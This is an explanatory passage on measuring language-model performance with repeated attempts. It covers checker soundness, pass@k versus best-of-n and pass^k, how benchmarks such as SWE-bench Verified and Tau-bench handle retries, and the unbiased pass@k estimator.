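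Variance is useful when a checker reliably rejects wrong proofs. If a model proves a certain theorem in 10% of its attempts, twenty independent attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one proof. A model that writes nearly the same attempt every time gains little from the other nineteen. The method still works if the checker rejects some correct proofs, but it needs more attempts.

A checker that is almost sound is different. If a model is right with probability p and the checker accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones, then

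share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, 98% of accepted answers are right when the model answers correctly 30% of the time, but only half are right when it answers correctly 1% of the time. Generating more answers raises the chance that at least one passes, but it doesn't improve these percentages. Small flaws in a checker therefore do the most harm on the hardest problems, where people are most tempted to make thousands of attempts.

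Tests for computer code are usually of this second kind, since a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests. Even a proof assistant guarantees only that the formal statement is true, so people still have to check that it matches what they meant.

### One success in ten tries

A sound checker can also change which model is better. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and another always solves the same 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

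| What counts as success | Model that solves every task 30% of the time | Model that always solves the same 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A single try | 30% | 60% |
| At least one of three tries | 66% | 60% |
| At least one of ten tries | 97% | 60% |
| Every one of ten tries | under 0.001% | 60% |

The general form of the second measure, at least one success in k tries, is called pass@k. It suits cases where a reliable checker can pick out the success, such as a proof assistant or a programmer who will read several suggestions. If checking were perfect and effortless, the first model would eventually solve every task, after 3.3 tries on average, while the second would still fail on 40% of them.

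The success rate for a single try is a suitable measure for a user who sees one answer and cannot check it. The chance of succeeding on every try matters most for systems that repeat a task without supervision, such as a customer-service agent that must apply the same refund policy to every caller.

Pass@10 is the accuracy that best-of-10 would achieve with a perfect scorer, not the accuracy a user gets with a reward model. In the table of right and wrong answers above, pass@5 is 97% and best-of-5 accuracy is 65%, so a developer who reported pass@5 for a product that relies on a reward model would overstate its accuracy.

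Benchmarks treat repeated attempts differently. SWE-bench Verified counts one recorded result per task, but because its leaderboard has ranked whole systems, an entrant could write several fixes and submit the one that its own checks favoured. The entrant's score would then be a best-of-n result. ExpertCrowd-SWE's five attempts per task are enough to estimate pass@k for any k up to five. The customer-service benchmark Tau-bench introduced pass^k, which measures success in all of k tries.

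In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models 80 times on each of the 30 questions in four maths contests. On the hardest contest, ranking the models by pass@2 instead of average accuracy changed the order of about 6 of the 190 pairs. Ranking them by a single try per question instead of the average of all 80 changed the order of about 20. In this case, luck in a single run affected the ranking more than the choice between the two measures did, though pass@k with a larger k could change the order more.

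Repeated runs also allow a better estimate of pass@k than making k tries and recording whether any succeeded. If a model succeeds c times in N tries at a task, the unbiased estimate is the chance that k of those tries, drawn at random without replacement, include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of N. With one success in ten tries, pass@5 is 50%. Treating the observed 10% as the true success rate would give 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and on average that method gives too low a figure. A benchmark that publishes c and N for every task lets readers work out whichever measure fits their use.
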